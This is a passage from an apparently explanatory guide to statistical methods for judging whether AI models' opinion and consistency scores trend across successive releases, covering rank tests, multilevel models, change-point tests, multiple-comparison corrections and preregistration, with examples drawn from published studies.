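| Steady trend | −0.10, −0.14, −0.18, −0.23, −0.27, −0.31 | −0.042 | 0.0028 | below 0.001 |
| One jump | −0.10, −0.11, −0.09, −0.30, −0.31, −0.29 | −0.038 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The average steps are almost the same. But in the second series, one step of −0.21 accounts for the whole change and the other four are tiny, so the average doesn't describe any of the five steps.

This test checks whether a typical release scores lower than the one before it, whereas Kendall's checks whether later releases tend to score lower than earlier ones. Its result is very sensitive to where the series begins and ends, because the average step is just the last score minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The releases in between affect only the estimated uncertainty.

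The t-test assumes that the steps roughly follow a bell curve, and five steps are far too few to check that. Researchers can avoid this assumption by using a permutation test that randomly reverses the signs of the steps. Five steps have 32 possible combinations of signs, so the test's smallest possible p-value is 2/32, the 0.063 in the table above.

Random error in the scores makes the average-step test conservative. If a release scores too high by luck, the step up to it is too high and the step after it is too low. The steps then vary more than the releases do, and the test can miss a real trend.

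### OpenAI's consistency scores

The consistency scores from Phan and colleagues, which measure even-handedness and not political lean, provide a real series to test. Eight OpenAI releases scored as follows:

| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.8 | 40.4 | 47.2 | 61.0 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |

Of the 28 pairs, 19 rise and 9 fall, so tau is 10/28 = 0.36, with p = 0.28. The average step is +2.3 points, but the steps range from −12.6 to +14.2, and the p-value for the average is 0.57. The last release is 16 points above the first, yet neither test provides good evidence of an upward trend.

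The result also depends on small decisions. GPT-4.1 and o3 came out in the same week, so their order carries little information about time, and swapping them lowers tau to 0.29 (p = 0.40). Phan and colleagues list two further OpenAI scores, 44.4 before GPT-4 and 40.6 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. With all ten scores in the listed order, tau is 0.16 (p = 0.60).

A high p-value here doesn't mean that the releases were stable. Kendall's test measures movement in one direction, so the rise to GPT-5 and the fall to GPT-5.2 largely cancel out.

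The six Claude scores in the same list (36.5, 44.7, 44.4, 50.6, 48.3 and 51.8) look much more like a trend. The later score is higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, which gives a tau of 0.73 and a p-value of 0.056. The average step is +3.1 points, with p = 0.19. Anthropic's models probably did become more even-handed on this measure, but six releases with two small dips are not quite enough to rule out an arbitrary order, and they are further from ruling out a random walk.

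### What several release lines add

A developer can't produce more past releases, but researchers can study more developers. Suppose four independent release lines have three releases each. A single line of three rises throughout with probability 1/6 if its order is arbitrary. All four lines rise, or all four fall, with probability

> 2 × (1/6)⁴ = 0.0015

A single line of three releases can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.33, so pooling several lines helps a great deal. Even if four independent lines are all random walks, equally likely to rise or fall at each step, the probability that all four rise at both steps or all four fall at both steps is only 2 × (1/4)⁴ = 0.0078.

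The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the four lines are independent. Developers train on much of the same web text, sometimes on answers from each other's models, and they respond to the same elections and government orders. If the lines always moved in two pairs, there would in effect be two lines, and the probability would be 2 × (1/6)² = 0.056. If all four moved together, it would be 0.33, the same as for a single line. The models on the market would still have moved, but the study would have observed one shared movement instead of four separate ones. Following the lines for longer solves this problem, but adding more developers who respond to the same events doesn't.

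A model line's opinions seldom move in the same direction at every release, so researchers need a test that allows for partial agreement. They can shuffle the order of releases within each line and count how often the shuffled lines show a trend as strong as the real one. Because releases never move between lines, adding a new developer's models can't by itself create a trend.

Parikh used this method on 58 models from six developers to test whether one-word answers were becoming more conventional, and concluded that there was no trend across the whole panel. When the lines mixed small models with flagships, the correlation between release order and unexpectedness was −0.27, and only 4.2 percent of 20,000 shuffles gave one as strong. Once Parikh separated small models from flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42). Parikh also concluded that answers became more conventional in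 four of the six lines, with a reversal in Claude's.

### A multilevel model of the trend

Rank tests don't estimate how fast opinions are changing. A *multilevel model* does, by describing answers that belong to releases, which in turn belong to release lines:

> score = line's intercept + slope × time + release effect + item effect + remaining noise

The *intercept* is a line's starting position, so Grok can start to the right of Claude without affecting the trend. The *slope* is the change per release or per year that the lines share. The *release effect* is one release's departure from its line's path, shared by all of its answers. It is a *random effect*, meaning the researcher treats the departures as draws from one distribution and estimates their spread.

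Without the release effect, every answer from a release that happens to lie left of the trend line would count as separate evidence about the slope. Social scientists have made this mistake with surveys repeated in the same countries over many years. Schmidt-Catran and Fairbrother (2016), in *The Random Effects in Multilevel Models*, show that researchers typically leave out at least one of the random effects they need, which makes their standard errors too small.

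An invented case shows by how much. On the 100-point scale, suppose releases typically depart from their line's path by 4 points, and the error in measuring each release is 1 point. For evenly spaced releases,

> standard error of the slope = √(4² + 1²) / √(sum of squared distances from the average time)

For four releases at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average time is 1.5 and the squared distances from it sum to 5. Leaving out the release effect removes the 4² from the formula.

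| Design | Standard error without the release effect | Standard error with it |
|---|---|---|
| One line of four releases | 0.45 | 1.84 |
| The same line with five times as many answers | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| One line of eight releases | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Four independent lines of four releases | 0.22 | 0.92 |

In the first design, a measured slope of −1.5 points per release would be more than three standard errors from zero without the release effect, but less than one with it. Collecting five times as many answers barely reduces the standard error, while waiting for four more releases cuts it by almost two-thirds, partly because the series then covers more than twice the time.

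The last row assumes that all four lines share one slope. If some developers' models move faster than others, or in the opposite direction, the statistical model also needs a *random slope*, a separate rate of change for each line. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019) warn in *Fixed and random effects models* that leaving out the random slope can again make standard errors too small. If the lines' slopes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error for the four lines would be 1.19 instead of 0.92.

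With so few lines, however, the software can hardly estimate how much the slopes vary. *Multilevel modelling of country effects* (2016) reports from simulations that estimates of country effects are likely to be unreliable when a study covers many people in only a few countries. Most such studies have more than four countries, and here there are only four developers. It may be safer to fit one slope for each line and run a t-test on the four slopes. With only four slopes, their average has to be 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96.

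The model above also assumes that one release's departure from the path is unrelated to the next one's. Steele's *Multilevel Models for Longitudinal Data* describes an extension that allows departures to be correlated over time. It would suit releases that inherit from one another, but three or four releases per line are too few to estimate the strength of the correlation.

### Large changes with no common direction

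Models can change a lot between releases without following a trend. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks (one on truthfulness, two on social bias and two on safety) and put every question in three prompt formats. This gave 40 changes in score between consecutive releases. The average change was 8.00 points, ignoring direction.

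An average of this kind is never zero, because even two samples from the same model differ by chance. To estimate how large it would be with no real change, the researchers pooled the share of correct answers over the three releases for each line, benchmark and prompt format. They then ran 5,000 simulations in which all three releases had this share. The average change in the simulations was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30.

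The releases differed by about 3.6 times as much as the simulated ones, but 19 of the 40 changes (47.5 percent) were downward, close to the half expected by chance. The published scores form 20 series of three releases, one for each line and benchmark. Five series rise throughout and four fall throughout, for a total of nine. On average, an arbitrary order would produce about seven such series, and random walks would produce ten. No benchmark's scores moved steadily in the same direction in all four lines.

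The conclusion from the truthfulness results also depends on the unit of analysis. Scores fell by an average of 3.10 points per release, and the researchers report a 95 percent interval from −4.50 to −1.73, but that interval covers only chance variation in the number of correct answers. The average changes per release were +4.5 points for Yi, −0.4 for Mistral, −7.6 for Gemma and −8.9 for Qwen. If each model line counts as one observation, the interval runs from about −13 to +7, so the results from these four lines don't establish a decline in open models generally.

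The researchers present the ratio of 3.6 as a description and not as a significance test, because simplifications in their simulation could make the 2.22 too high or too low. They kept only totals, not the answers to individual questions, so the simulation ignores that every release answered the same questions. It also treats the three prompt formats as independent. In addition, both changes in a line share its middle release, which makes their intervals too narrow.

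The study's conclusions don't extend to closed models or to models with more than 12 billion parameters, and four of its five benchmarks were modified versions. Some of the compared releases also differ in size. The last two Yi releases, with 6 and 9 billion parameters, came out at the same time, so the difference between them isn't a change over time. Across the five steps where size stayed constant, the average change was still 7.68 points. The study supports measuring every new release afresh, but it isn't evidence that trustworthiness is rising or falling.

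### Steps and turning points

Kendall's test gave a p-value of 0.27 for the invented series with one jump, even though the jump is obvious on a chart. A *change-point test* suits such a series better. The researcher splits the series at every possible place, calculates the difference between the averages before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. In the invented series, the largest difference is 0.20, for the split between the third and fourth releases.

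To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the six scores and repeats the whole search each time. Of the 720 possible orders, 72 keep the three higher scores together at one end, which produces a difference of 0.20. The p-value is therefore 72/720 = 0.10, the smallest possible for a step in the middle of six releases. With four releases on each side of the step, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

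Researchers need to repeat the search for the largest jump in every shuffle. If they instead test the jump they found on the chart as though they had chosen it beforehand, the test doesn't account for the other places where they would have noticed one.

Parikh's study shows how much a trend test can depend on which models are included. Claude's answers became more conventional over its first nine releases, then several later releases, including Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5, moved back. When Parikh ended Claude's series just before Fable 5, the correlation across all six developers strengthened from −0.27 to −0.43 and the p-value fell from 0.042 to 0.001. In the analysis that separated small models from flagships, leaving Claude out lowered the p-value from 0.42 to 0.014. Parikh made both cuts after seeing the data and therefore calls these results exploratory. The cutoff before Fable 5 also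 doesn't mark a clean reversal, since Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed close to the conventional end.

Researchers don't need to search for the date of a change if something outside the data fixes it. When Musk promised to change Grok's answers in July 2025, they could have named the next release as the possible step before testing it. Comparing the releases on either side, with enough items and wordings, can then show that they differ. Researchers still need later releases to show that the change lasted.

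### Testing many topics at once

A study of 12 political topics has 12 chances to find a trend. If the topics were independent and each topic's scores across four releases were in random order, at least one topic would rise at every release or fall at every release 65 percent of the time (1 − (11/12)¹²). A report that "models are moving left on immigration" is weak evidence of a trend if the researchers also tested 11 other topics and don't mention them.

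The simplest correction divides the 5 percent level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 for 12 topics. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. With five releases, no topic can pass even the first comparison, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.017. With six, a topic can pass if its score rises every time or falls every time, which gives a p-value of 0.0028. If the test instead assumes that scores change by a random step from one release to the next, at least ten releases are needed.

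In *The Moving Target*, scores on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, rise in 10 of the 12 pairs of releases within the four lines. Shuffling within lines gives a p-value of 0.063, which some researchers would call suggestive. But BBQ is the most consistent of five benchmarks, and multiplying by five to correct for that raises the p-value to 0.32.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test that could have produced the headline result. Bosnjakovic applied Holm's method to the comparisons between developers within each of 18 traits, but not across the traits. If there were no real differences, about one trait in 18 could still show a false difference. That error rate can't explain the 15 traits where Bosnjakovic found differences, though repeated answers from the same few models might explain some of them.

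Significant changes at many single releases don't establish a trend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares the mood of Reddit posts before and after 35 model releases. The mood changed significantly for 17 of them, when chance alone would produce about two. Yet the average effect of eight OpenAI releases was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.46 for the share of positive posts and 0.25 for the share of negative ones). These were people's reactions, not models' opinions, but real changes in opinion scores at many releases could also cancel out over the series.

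It is usually better to choose one main score in advance, such as the average over all topics, and test it without correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers can then report the separate topics as exploratory results and state how many topics they tested. The average may not change at all if topics move in opposite directions, so researchers who expect this should name the topics and their directions beforehand.

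### Registering the hypothesis

Researchers *preregister* a study by publishing a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. For a release series, they should name the releases, the main score, the expected direction, the test, and how they will treat refusals and withdrawn models. They should also state whether the time axis is release order or calendar date. The gaps between releases in *The Moving Target* ranged from zero to nine months, so this choice can change the slope considerably.

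Registering a predicted direction makes a small series slightly more useful, but only if researchers do it before seeing any of the scores. If they predict a move to the left across four releases, only one of the 24 possible orders fits perfectly, and the p-value for that order is 0.042 instead of 0.083. Inheritance is still a problem, because a random walk would produce the same order 12.5 percent of the time.

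Most hypotheses about release trends come from releases that people have already tested, so registering a prediction works best for future releases. Suppose researchers notice a move to the left in the existing releases and then predict that each of the next five will score further left than the one before. If every step is equally likely to go either way, all five predictions come true with probability (1/2)⁵ = 0.031. The earlier releases don't count as evidence in this test because they suggested the hypothesis. At the current rate, a company like OpenAI may put out five releases in less than a year, though five in a single price tier would take longer.

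Researchers should also register in advance how large a trend would have to be to matter. *The Randomness Floor* (2026), a study of randomness in models' word choices, preregistered its tests, and one of them found a drift across outputs in the order they were produced. The p-value was below 0.00000000000001, but the slope was only about 0.000015 per output, and the likely cause was the hardware or its numerical precision during long runs. A huge number of answers can make almost any drift statistically significant, including one caused by the equipment.

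The remedy recommended in that study, shuffling the order of prompts and settings, also applies to a series of releases. If researchers test the oldest release first and the newest last, a slow drift in the equipment will look like a trend across releases. Sending requests to all the available releases in random order prevents this.
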